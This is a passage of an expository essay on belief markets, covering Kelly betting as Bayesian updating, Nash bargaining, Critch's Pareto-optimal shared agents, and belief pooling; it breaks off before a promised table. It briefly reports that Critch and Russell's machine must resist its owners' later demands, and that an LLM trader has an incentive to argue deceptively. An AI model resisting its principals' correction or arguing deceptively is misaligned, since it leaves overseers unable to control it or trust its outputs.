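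Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, explain why a market that makes decisions needs this restriction. An expert who can profit when a project goes badly has a reason to give bad advice. Rewarding experts for accurate forecasts of the outcome can also encourage bad advice. Suppose the best action could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action always leads to the same poor outcome. Under the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, an honest forecaster expects to earn 0.25 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore give the expert a share of what the decision earns. They prove that this scheme can reward an expert for honestly reporting the best action and its expected value, but not for further details about the outcome.

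A BRIA makes better decisions but provides less information than a logical inductor. Its estimate is one number about one option, while a logical inductor prices many related statements, and its prices eventually obey the laws of probability. A hypothesis that can only identify an option as bad earns nothing unless it can recommend something better. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could strengthen their criterion to make the estimates coherent, and whether the theory can help build better practical systems.

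Other designs recover some of the missing forecasts. Chen and colleagues' randomised method can reward honest forecasts for every action, but it has to multiply the score when the agent takes an unlikely action, by 100 if the action had a 1% chance. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, instead makes several forecasters compete for a fixed total score. One forecaster can gain only if another loses, which removes their incentive to influence the action, and the decision maker can choose the best action without randomising.

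## Why does Kelly betting reproduce Bayesian updating and Nash bargaining?

A subagent in a belief market needs a rule for how much to stake. A trader in logical induction can use any formula its budget allows, and a hypothesis in a BRIA's auction bids the whole reward it promises. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out which stakes make a gambler's wealth grow fastest. If every subagent follows Kelly's rule, the market price changes the way a single reasoner's probabilities change with evidence.

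### How much to stake

Kelly imagined a gambler who receives advance reports of results over an unreliable wire and can still bet at the original odds. Suppose each report is right 60% of the time and a winning bet pays even money. Staking everything on every report gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by 20% per bet. But the first wrong report leaves the gambler with nothing, and one is certain to come eventually.

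Kelly maximised the long-run growth rate instead. Staking a fraction $f$ multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1+f$ after a win and $1-f$ after a loss, so the average growth per bet, in logarithms, is

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest at $f = 0.2$, where wealth typically grows by about 2% per bet. At $f = 0.5$ it typically shrinks by about 3% per bet, even though expected wealth rises by 10%. Kelly showed that a gambler using the best fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone using a different fixed fraction and stay ahead.

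The logarithm appears because a gambler who reinvests multiplies gains instead of adding them. It doesn't depend on how much the gambler enjoys money. In Kelly's contrasting example, a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, but not reinvest his winnings, should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected profit. Kelly's rule suits subagents in an internal market because their wealth carries over from one bet to the next.

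At even odds, staking 20 of 100 dollars on heads has the same result as staking 60 on heads and 40 on tails, because 40 dollars of each bet cancel out. At any odds, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut, a Kelly bettor divides all its wealth among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities and, as Kelly put it, "ignores the posted odds".

### Wealth shares as probabilities

Suppose subagent $i$ has a wealth share $w_i$ and believes that a coin will land heads with probability $p_i$. It spends $w_i p_i$ on contracts that pay 1 if the coin lands heads, and the rest on contracts that pay 1 if it lands tails. If a heads contract costs $p$, the subagent gets $w_i p_i / p$ of them. The market neither creates nor destroys money, so after heads these contracts must pay out exactly the total wealth, which is 1:

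$$\sum_i \frac{w_i p_i}{p} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \sum_i w_i p_i.$$

The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth. After heads, subagent $i$ has a new wealth share of

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\, p_i}{p}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying it by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation, then dividing by the overall probability of the observation. Here the hypothesis is "subagent $i$ is right", and its probability is the subagent's wealth share.

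Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derived both formulas and simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors. The bettors started with equal wealth and had fixed beliefs, chosen at random between 0 and 1, about how often an event would happen. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. By then, wealth had concentrated around the bettors who believed the probability was about two thirds. Although no bettor's beliefs had changed, the distribution of wealth closely matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with all probabilities equally likely.

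Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. They measure accuracy by log loss, which charges a forecaster $-\ln q$ for giving probability $q$ to what then happened. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.11 if it comes true, and a forecast of 0.5 costs 0.69. If $L$ is the market's total loss and $L_i$ is subagent $i$'s, then

$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i},$$

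where $w_i$ is the subagent's starting share. The proof is short. Each round multiplies the subagent's share by the ratio of its probability to the market's, so its final share is $w_i e^{L - L_i}$, which can't exceed 1. With 100 equally rich subagents, the market's total loss can exceed the best subagent's by at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, however many rounds they play.

### One bettor or two

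An example in Garrabrant's essay series *Geometric Rationality* compares two Kelly bettors with a single Bayesian. Each bettor has 100 dollars. One thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and the other thinks 10%. An outsider offers them even odds. The Bayesian has 200 dollars and initially thinks the two bettors are equally likely to be right.

| | 60% bettor | 10% bettor | The pair together | One Bayesian |
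|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting wealth | $100 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| First bet | $20 on heads | $80 on tails | $60 on tails | $60 on tails |
| Wealth after heads | $120 | $20 | $140 | $140 |
| Second bet | $24 on heads | $16 on tails | $8 on heads | $8 on heads |

The Bayesian first gives heads a probability of 35%, so it puts 70 dollars on heads and 130 on tails, a net bet of 60 on tails. The 60% bettor had given heads six times the probability that the 10% bettor did, so after heads the Bayesian trusts the two in the ratio 6:1. Their balances of 120 and 20 dollars are in the same ratio. The Bayesian's new probability of heads is

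$$\frac{6}{7}\times 0.6 + \frac{1}{7}\times 0.1 = \frac{37}{70} \approx 0.529,$$

which leads to a bet of 8 dollars on heads.

If the two had bet against each other instead, the price of heads would have been 0.35. After heads they would have had about $171 and $29, again a ratio of 6:1. The odds affect the pair's total wealth, but their relative wealth depends only on their beliefs and the outcome.

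An outsider who saw only the net bets of two Kelly bettors could not tell whether they came from one bettor or two, because adding two proportional splits gives another proportional split. Likewise, a bettor with 100 dollars who gives heads a 60% chance bets like two smaller bettors, one with 60 dollars who is certain of heads and one with 40 dollars who is certain of tails.

This would not work if bettors put everything on the outcome they thought likelier. The pair would then bet 100 dollars on each side and their bets would cancel out, while the single Bayesian would bet all 200 on tails. Merging or splitting bettors would change the group's decision, so bettors would have a reason to fight over who belonged to which group. Under Kelly betting, a subagent gains nothing by splitting into two copies with half its wealth each.

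### Separate balances and honest beliefs

The pair's bets match the Bayesian's only if each bettor stakes its own money according to its real belief. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, study a group that averages its members' reported probabilities and then bets a common pot. Each member values the pot by its logarithm, as a Kelly bettor does, but still has a reason to exaggerate the probabilities it reports.

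Suppose the two bettors pooled their 200 dollars in this way and knew each other's beliefs. The 60% bettor would report 100% and the 10% bettor would report 0%, each to move the average towards its own belief. The average would be 50%, so at even odds the group would not bet. Honest reports would have averaged 35% and led to a bet of 60 dollars on tails. With separate balances, there is no shared bet to influence, and a bettor who acts on an exaggerated belief risks too much of its own money.

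Even with separate balances, a subagent may have a reason to misstate its beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that bettors take the price as given, but a subagent rich enough to move the price could profit by holding back part of its order.

### A bargain between possible selves

Nash bargaining is a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if the parties fail to agree. The rule picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. If some parties should count for more than others, the rule first raises each party's gain to the power of that party's weight.

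Before the toss, the 60% bettor has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. Garrabrant treats them as parties to the decision, with weights equal to their probabilities. If they would end up with $x_H$ and $x_T$ dollars, and their disagreement point is zero, the Nash product is

$$x_H^{0.6}\, x_T^{0.4}.$$

Its logarithm is $0.6\ln x_H + 0.4\ln x_T$, the expected logarithm of wealth, which a Kelly bettor maximises. The two rules therefore always choose the same bet.

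With 100 dollars and even odds, $x_H$ and $x_T$ must add up to 200. The Nash product is highest when $x_H$ is 120 and $x_T$ is 80, which means betting 20 dollars on heads. Maximising expected wealth would mean betting all 100 dollars, which would leave one self with 200 dollars and the other with nothing, and the winner could not send money to the loser. That bet has a Nash product of zero, so it cannot be the Nash bargaining solution.

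The equivalence depends on two further conditions:

- **The disagreement point is zero.** If the selves could each fall back on the 100 dollars they already have, no bet at even odds would benefit both, and they would agree not to bet.
- **Each self values money in proportion to its amount.** If a self with $x$ dollars valued them at $\ln(1+x)$, the selves would agree to bet about 17 dollars instead of 20.

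The first condition is hard to justify on bargaining grounds alone, since a bettor who can't decide on a bet normally keeps its money. One could defend it by treating each self as already owning its share of the wealth, 60 dollars for the heads self and 40 for the tails self. But this assumes the proportional split that the bargain was supposed to explain. The equivalence helps us understand Kelly betting, but Kelly's argument about long-run growth is a stronger reason to bet this way.

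Garrabrant calls methods that tend to maximise an expected logarithm "geometric rationality". They include Kelly betting, Nash bargaining and, arguably, Bayesian updating. Such methods can conflict with the standard axioms of expected utility when applied to parties with different goals.

Economists have also linked betting to Nash bargaining with the bettors themselves as the parties. In a parimutuel market, such as a racetrack pool, the people who backed the winner share all the stakes. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) explains that the equilibrium of such a market maximises the product of the bettors' utilities, each raised to the power of the bettor's wealth. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) traces the corresponding optimisation problem to Eisenberg and Gale in 1959.

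Unlike Kelly bettors, these bettors maximise expected winnings, so they stake everything on whichever outcome looks underpriced. In the example, the 60% bettor would put 100 dollars on heads and the 10% bettor would put 100 dollars on tails, which would make the price 0.5 instead of 0.35. By their own beliefs, they would expect to win 120 and 180 dollars. With Kelly betting, each would expect about 127 dollars from the same pool. The price of 0.5 is also the average they reached by exaggerating, and Chambers and colleagues prove that this match holds in general for equally rich bettors.

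### When the bookmaker takes a cut

Suppose a winning bet earns a profit of only 95 cents per dollar. If the 60% bettor still puts 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails, it ends up with 117 dollars after heads or 78 after tails. If it instead bets 17.90 dollars on heads and keeps the rest, it has 117 after heads or about 82 after tails. Betting on both sides wastes money on fees, so the two possible selves can do better by cancelling their opposing bets.

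Kelly's rule for this case also gives 17.90 dollars. If a winning bet earns $b$ dollars per dollar staked, the best fraction to stake is

$$f = p - \frac{1-p}{b},$$

or zero if this is negative. The bettor can no longer ignore the odds. With a 60% chance of winning, it should not bet at all if a win earns less than about 67 cents per dollar.

Fees also make it matter whether the two bettors bet separately or together. If they bet separately, the pair would stake 17.90 dollars on heads and 79.50 on tails, paying fees on bets that partly cancel. A single Bayesian with their combined wealth would stake 56.30 on tails. The pair can match this if they first bet against each other without fees and take only their net bet to the bookmaker. An internal market lets subagents do this.

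### Staking less than the Kelly amount

Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount to reduce the swings in their wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as making a full Kelly bet on the belief

$$\lambda p_i + (1-\lambda)p,$$

a compromise between the bettor's own probability and the market price. Equivalently, a bettor who stakes half the Kelly amount is like two bettors with half the wealth each, one making full Kelly bets and one not betting. The price is still an average of beliefs, but each belief's weight is now the bettor's wealth multiplied by $\lambda$.

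When bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, wealth no longer follows Bayes' rule for their own beliefs. Under that rule, a bettor that kept winning would give its own judgement more weight relative to the market price, but a half-Kelly bettor always weights the two equally. Wealth therefore moves between bettors more slowly. When Beygelzimer and colleagues had 100 bettors stake a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile because recent events affected it more than older ones. It closely followed a running frequency in which each event's weight fell by 4% per round.

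Slower learning can be an advantage when no subagent is right. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated two bettors who put the chance of an event at 30% and 80% when it was really 60%. When both made full Kelly bets, the 80% bettor ended up with all the money and the price settled at 0.8. When both staked 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived and the average price was about 0.6. Bayes' rule assumes one hypothesis is true, so when none is, it settles on the least inaccurate one even if a mixture would be better.

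The improvement in that example was unusually large. Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), in *Far from the madding crowd*, find that prices under fractional Kelly betting generally do not converge to the true probabilities, even on average. But when more than one bettor survives, the average price is still closer to the true probabilities than any single bettor's belief is.

### Other attitudes to risk

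In *Machine Learning Markets*, Storkey (2011) shows that how a market combines beliefs depends on what the traders maximise. The table gives the price for three equally rich traders who put the probability of an event at 99%, 60% and 60%.

| What each trader maximises | How the market combines beliefs | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Expected logarithm of wealth (Kelly) | Average weighted by wealth | 0.73 |
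| Expected wealth, with no debt allowed | A kind of median | 0.60 |
| Expected value of $-e^{-x}$, where $x$ is wealth | Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.86 |

The first rule is linear pooling and the third is logarithmic pooling, so a designer can get either one by choosing the traders' utility function. Under the third rule, a trader's wealth has no effect on its bets, so the market can't learn by moving money between traders. A trader can also gain influence over the price by entering more than once. If the 99% trader entered twice, the price would rise from 0.86 to 0.92.

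Storkey describes the second rule as a median weighted by wealth, but this is not exact. Suppose three equally rich traders put the probability of an event at 90%, 80% and 70%. The median is 80%, but at a price of 0.8 the buyers would have to supply 80% of the money, and only two of the traders, who hold two thirds of it, would be willing to buy. The price is therefore 0.7. Chambers and colleagues give the exact rule for $n$ equally rich traders, which is to add $1/n, 2/n, \ldots, (n-1)/n$ to the list of beliefs and take the median of the whole list.

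*Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) extended the analysis to traders who can be more or less cautious than Kelly bettors but still stake in proportion to their wealth. Wealth still follows Bayes' rule, but with each trader's own belief replaced by an "effective belief" that depends on the market price. Splitting a trader in two still changes nothing. If all the traders are equally cautious, and more cautious than Kelly bettors, the price gives extra weight to outcomes they agree on.

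The researchers tested markets in which 20 decision trees traded on seven classification problems. With traders of varying caution, the market's probabilities were more accurate than those of a random forest, the standard way of averaging such trees. In letter recognition, making the traders more cautious helped more than letting their wealth change. The trees were about equally good, so moving money between them could gain little. Storkey and colleagues found that wealth changes helped much more when some traders were poor predictors.

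Each trader in these markets also divided its wealth equally among all the training examples and bet on them at once, instead of reinvesting after each one. This moves the wealth shares towards the best mixture of traders, as in a standard method for fitting mixture models, instead of concentrating the wealth in a single trader.

### A language-model market without wealth

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simpler kind of belief market with two copies of the same language model. One copy, the market maker, answers a yes-or-no question with a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The other, the trader, writes a one-sentence argument intended to move that probability as far as possible. The market maker then gives a new probability based on all the trader's arguments so far. The exchange stops after ten judgements or when the last three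 probabilities are within 0.2 of one another.

Neither copy has any wealth to stake, so the trader loses nothing by being wrong. Its instructions are to move the price, whether or not that brings it closer to the truth. A Kelly bettor that pushed the price away from the truth would tend to lose money and influence. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that their trader has an incentive to make deceptive arguments, but did not test how well the method resists them.

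They tested 16 models on five benchmarks. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the market maker's first answer to its last.

| Benchmark | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
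| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark. Medium-sized models tended to gain the most. Qwen 8B improved by 11 to 18 points, while the smallest Qwen model barely changed. Gho and colleagues suggest that very small models can't make good use of the arguments, while large ones have less room to improve.

The gain is measured against the model's own first answer, so some of it may come from revising the answer several times. A fairer test would let the model revise its answer the same number of times without a trader. Gho and colleagues also compared their method with debate between models, and report that their method's accuracy was up to 8% higher.

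Constantine, Pan and Ganesh, in *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, describe a system in which communities of language-model agents prove theorems and evolve according to their profits and losses in a market. Their experiments are preliminary, and one question they examine is whether this selection produces more profitable agents.

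## Why would a shared agent come to favour the principal who predicts better?

Kelly bettors' shares of wealth change by Bayes' rule because they stake money on their beliefs. Influence over an agent can follow the same rule even without money. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two principals, people or organisations that jointly own a machine and want it to act for both. They have different goals and disagree about how the world works. Before the machine starts, they agree on its policy, which fixes what it will do after any series of observations.

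The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the principals have the same beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The weights stay fixed whatever the agent observes, so the principals only have to bargain over the two weights. If their beliefs differ, fixed weights can leave both principals worse off than they need to be, even when they disagree only about something neither cares about.

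### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to find a cake. It can give the whole cake to Alice or to Bob, or split it in half. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will have a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The colour doesn't affect how much either of them would enjoy it.

An even split is worth 20 to each. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to an even split.

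No fixed weights can produce it. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, the robot scores giving Alice the cake at $30r$, splitting it at 20 and giving it to Bob at $30(1-r)$. Whatever the colour, Bob gets everything if $r$ is below 1/3, Alice gets everything if $r$ is above 2/3, and they share if $r$ is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but one of them would still expect at most 20.

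### The theorem

Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal, by the principals' own beliefs at the start, only if there are initial weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that the machine always chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{j} w_j \; P_j(\text{observations} \mid \text{past actions}) \; \mathbb{E}_j\left[\,U_j \mid \text{history}, a\,\right].$$

Here $P_j$ is the probability that principal $j$ gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and $\mathbb{E}_j[U_j]$ is that principal's expected utility by its own beliefs. Conversely, any policy that follows this formula throughout is Pareto optimal.

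Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the scores for giving it to Alice and giving it to Bob swap.

A smaller disagreement would not lead to a bet. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, giving Alice all of a red cake would score 18 and splitting it would score 20, so the robot would split it. The principals would agree to this, since each would expect only 18 from the bet.

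The proof has three steps:

1. The machine can choose between two policies by tossing a coin at the start. The pairs of expected utilities that it can achieve therefore form a convex shape, one without dents. Every Pareto optimal pair lies on the outer edge of this shape, where it maximises some weighted sum $w_1\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$.
2. The same sum is the expected utility of a single imaginary agent that believes a hidden coin has already settled everything. With probability $w_1$, the world works as principal 1 believes and principal 1's goals are the right ones. With probability $w_2$, the same is true of principal 2.
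3. The imaginary agent learns about the hidden coin from its observations. By Bayes' rule, its probability for each side is proportional to the initial weight times the probability that this principal gave to the observations.

If the principals have the same beliefs, the observations multiply both weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights never changes. Harsanyi's result is this special case.

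The hidden coin is a fiction that links facts to values, since neither principal thinks a red cake is evidence that Alice's wishes matter more. Critch suggests that if people roughly follow such a policy in their own minds, switching goals after new evidence might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

### Stakes without money

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare the policy to a bet on trivia. Two people might bet 100 dollars on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, though neither would base any important decision on the answer. The date still matters to whoever holds the money, because it determines whom to pay.

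In the cake example, Alice and Bob are betting the robot's service. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that the cake is green, so she gives up her half of a green cake in return for Bob's half of a red one. Bob thinks the deal is equally good for him. If the robot could make another such trade that both would welcome, its policy would not be Pareto optimal. A Pareto optimal policy therefore settles every such bet as the observations come in.

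A principal's weight works like a wealth share in some ways, but whereas a subagent in a control auction pays each time it chooses an action, Alice loses no weight when the robot serves her. She loses weight only when she gave an observation a lower probability than Bob did, so a principal who forecasts well can direct the robot for as long as the forecasts stay accurate.

### Two goals on a frozen lake

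In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tried the idea in FrozenLake, a simulated grid of icy squares. Principal 1 wants the machine to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 20% chance of sliding the machine onto the wrong square. The researchers calculated the machine's policy in advance with a standard planning method.

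In the first run, every move succeeded. The machine set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 at frame 9, after eight successes. Principal 2 had given each success a probability of 0.8, so the eight successes cut its weight relative to principal 1's by a factor of about six ($0.8^8 \approx 0.17$).

The researchers also estimated the reward that principal 2, the losing principal, would expect at each frame. They ran 100 simulations from each frame in a world that worked as principal 2 believed. Until frame 9, principal 2 thought the machine had a good chance of reaching goal 2. Its expected reward then fell sharply. Its weight had been falling since the first move, but until the machine turned, principal 2 could see little sign in its expected reward that it was losing.

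In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Principal 1 had given this failure a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. The machine went to goal 2. If principal 1 had given failure even a 1% chance, the same event would have cut its relative weight by a factor of 20 but left it some influence.

In the runs, the machine behaved as the theorem predicts, but the simulated environment was very small. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one referee asked for more demanding tests. Another objected to the name, because the machine plans from models it already has and does not learn from rewards by trial and error.

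### Power over values

Under the theorem, the principal who forecasts more accurately gains more control over what the machine tries to achieve, even though forecasting well doesn't make someone's goals better. Even a small advantage adds up. Suppose Alice gives rain a 60% chance each day, Bob gives it 50%, and it rains on 60 days out of 100. If they started with equal weights, Alice's is now about 7.5 times Bob's, even if the machine's work has nothing to do with the weather.

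Critch replies that he derived this shift in priorities from Pareto optimality rather than assuming it, and that principals who reject it are turning down a deal both would prefer. But Pareto optimality is a weak standard. He acknowledges that a machine that serves only principal 1 also meets it. The formula does not guarantee each principal at least what it could have had without cooperating. A NeurIPS referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality at all, since they often prefer a fairer outcome.

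The theorem also assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Alice expects a red cake because she has seen the baker's order book, Bob should revise his forecast instead of betting against her. Critch suggests that principals in this position might trade information for weight, but leaves the terms for future work.

### Renegotiating and lying

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would like to go back to an even split. Critch and Russell note that their approach could make negotiations more successful only if the principals still honour the contract after its bets are settled.

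Suppose Bob can force an even split whenever he loses, but Alice can't. By her own beliefs, Alice then expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18, which is less than the 20 she would get by not betting, so she won't agree to the policy. If both can force a split, the cake is always shared and the bet is worthless. The machine must therefore be able to resist its owners' later demands. Critch and Russell acknowledge that principals usually keep some control over such a system, which their model leaves out.

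Principals may also lie about their beliefs, and the method does not always discourage this. One NeurIPS referee thought it would, because a principal gains by supplying a model that fits the observations, but the cake example is a counterexample. Suppose the weights start out equal and Alice, who knows Bob's forecast, claims to be only 50% sure of red.

| | Weights after red (Alice : Bob) | Red cake | Weights after green (Alice : Bob) | Green cake | Alice's real expectation |
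|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice says 90% | 9 : 1 | Alice | 1 : 9 | Bob | 27 |
| Alice says 50% | 5 : 1 | Alice | 5 : 9 | Split | 29 |

If Alice understates her confidence, she keeps enough weight to get half of a green cake and still gets all of a red one. Bob's expectation falls to 18. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that a full theory of negotiation would have to solve.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

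In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Philippe Mongin (2015) attacks the principle behind the theorem, that a group should do whatever all its members prefer. He imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. One group would be glad to see the old way of life disappear, and thinks the bridge will bring in enough foreign goods and ideas to make that happen. The other group wants to keep the old way of life, and thinks the bridge will leave it intact while adding a little convenience.

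Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. The two groups agree on the bridge only because they disagree about both what it will do and what would be good. He argues that an outside organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge, though it isn't a reason to refuse either.

Alice and Bob's agreement has the same structure. If the chance of a red cake is $p$, the bet is worth $30p$ to Alice and $30(1-p)$ to Bob. For both to do better than 20, $p$ would have to be above 2/3 and below 1/3, so nobody with a single estimate of $p$ could think the bet is good for both of them.

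Mongin had already shown that this conflict is general. An observer who maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference has to copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, if such an observer is possible at all. Mongin's theorem assumes that an outcome has the same utility whatever the facts turn out to be, so it does not apply to Critch's machine, whose goals depend on the hidden coin.

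### Dietrich's rule

Dietrich (2021, *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*) looks for a way to combine people's preferences that does not reward this kind of agreement. The group should maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and its preferences should not change abruptly when its members' preferences change slightly. The group has to respect unanimity only when its members have exactly the same beliefs.

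This last condition is weak because people can agree on a probability for opposite reasons. In Dietrich's example, everyone believes that Brexit harms the British economy, some because they think the government's advisers said so and were right, others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. An earlier proposal by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respected unanimity whenever people agreed on the probabilities that affected the choice, even if their reasons were opposite.

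When there are at least three possible states of the world, only one family of rules meets all the conditions. If person $i$ has utility function $u_i$ and gives state $s$ the probability $p_i(s)$, the group has

$$u = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(s) \propto \prod_i p_i(s)^{\beta_i},$$

where the $\beta_i$ are not negative and add up to 1. The first formula is a weighted sum of values and the second is logarithmic pooling of beliefs.

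Dietrich illustrates the rule with two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Gentleman 1 values winning at 1 and losing at −5. Gentleman 2 values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. Gentleman 1 wins if he is stronger, and gentleman 2 wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. They then learn that gentleman 2 does not have a better weapon.

| | Chance that gentleman 1 wins, before | Value of duel, before | Chance that gentleman 1 wins, after | Value of duel, after |
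|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 85% | 0.10 | 94% | 0.67 |
| Gentleman 2 | 15% | 0.85 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Group, linear pooling | 50% | −0.75 | 72% | −0.19 |
| Group, logarithmic pooling | 51% | −0.74 | 80% | 0.01 |

Both men want to fight from the start because each expects to win, but under either pooling rule the group at first prefers not to. Under linear pooling, updating the group's earlier beliefs on the news raises gentleman 1's chance of winning to 83%, which would make the duel worth fighting. Averaging the two men's updated beliefs gives only 72%, so the group contradicts itself. Logarithmic pooling gives 80% whether the group pools or updates first.

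With equal weights, the rule assigns equal probability to a red cake and a green one, and the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. The weights on values do not depend on anyone's beliefs, so Alice can't gain influence over the robot's goals by forecasting well.

### Problems with pooling

The result of logarithmic pooling can depend on how finely the designer divides up the possibilities. Suppose Alice and Bob both give rain a 50% chance. If the designer lists morning rain and afternoon rain separately, Alice might give them 40% and 10%, and Bob 10% and 40%. The equally weighted logarithmic pool then gives rain a total of only 44%, while linear pooling would keep it at 50%. Dietrich replies that listing more possibilities tends to change people's own probabilities too, so linear pooling is not stable in practice either.

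*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) shows that linear pooling can also update consistently if the members start out agreeing on the probabilities of some propositions and new information concerns only those. The gentlemen don't meet this condition because one put the chance of a better weapon at 10% and the other at 70%. If both had said 40%, averaging before the news would have given the same result as averaging after it.

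Certainty causes another problem for logarithmic pooling. On the frozen lake, principal 1 gave slipping a probability of zero. Zero times anything is zero, so the pooled probability would also be zero if principal 1 had any weight at all. The machine would plan as if it could never slip, and after the first slip it could not use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs. Desai and colleagues' machine instead stopped giving principal 1 any weight at that point.

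Both kinds of pooling can also go wrong when people have private information. In an example adapted from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, look at it and put it back. Both draw white. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other did too, and therefore a 10% chance that the number of white draws is even. Either kind of pooling gives 10%. But an observer who knows how the draws work can infer from these two answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. The two people would realise this too if they heard each other's answers.

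### Owners and designers

Mongin's objection concerns what an impartial observer should do, whereas Critch asks what two parties would agree to. If Alice and Bob could each expect 25 from a robot of their own, they would turn down a shared robot that always splits the cake, but accept one that settles their bet. Critch's larger concern is that nations unable to agree on a shared AI system might race to build separate ones, leaving less time to make them safe. An agreement may help prevent such a race even if it rests on conflicting beliefs.

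This argument is much weaker for a single robot, because its subagents never had to consent to anything. A designer can give more weight to the beliefs of subagents that forecast well and keep the weights on their goals fixed. This requires knowing each subagent's beliefs and values separately, but a bid for control combines them in one number.

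## Does wealth flow to the subagent that is right?

In Critch's theorem, accurate forecasts bring a principal more influence. Economists have long made a similar claim about markets, that traders with wrong beliefs lose wealth to accurate traders until the accurate ones set the prices. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces this market selection hypothesis to the 1950s and 1960s. Paul Cootner, for example, argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would grow richer, which would give their forecasts more weight in the price. Armen Alchian had pointed out in 1950 that selection can only favour the best of those present, comparing it to a race that somebody wins even if every runner is slow.

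### How fast the better forecaster pulls ahead

Relative entropy measures how far a belief is from the truth. If outcome $s$ has a true probability of $q_s$ and a bettor gives it a probability of $p_s$, the relative entropy is

$$I = \sum_s q_s \ln\frac{q_s}{p_s}.$$

The relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to a bettor's belief is zero if the belief is exactly right and positive otherwise. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows that it determines how fast wealth moves between Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs. On average, the logarithm of the ratio of two bettors' wealth changes each round by the difference between their relative entropies. The market price cancels out because both bettors pay it.

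Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One bettor knows this and another believes the chance is 50%. Heads multiplies the ratio of their wealth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in the logarithm is

$$0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.020.$$

A hundredfold lead is a difference of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so it takes about 229 rounds. The table compares other mistaken bettors with the accurate one.

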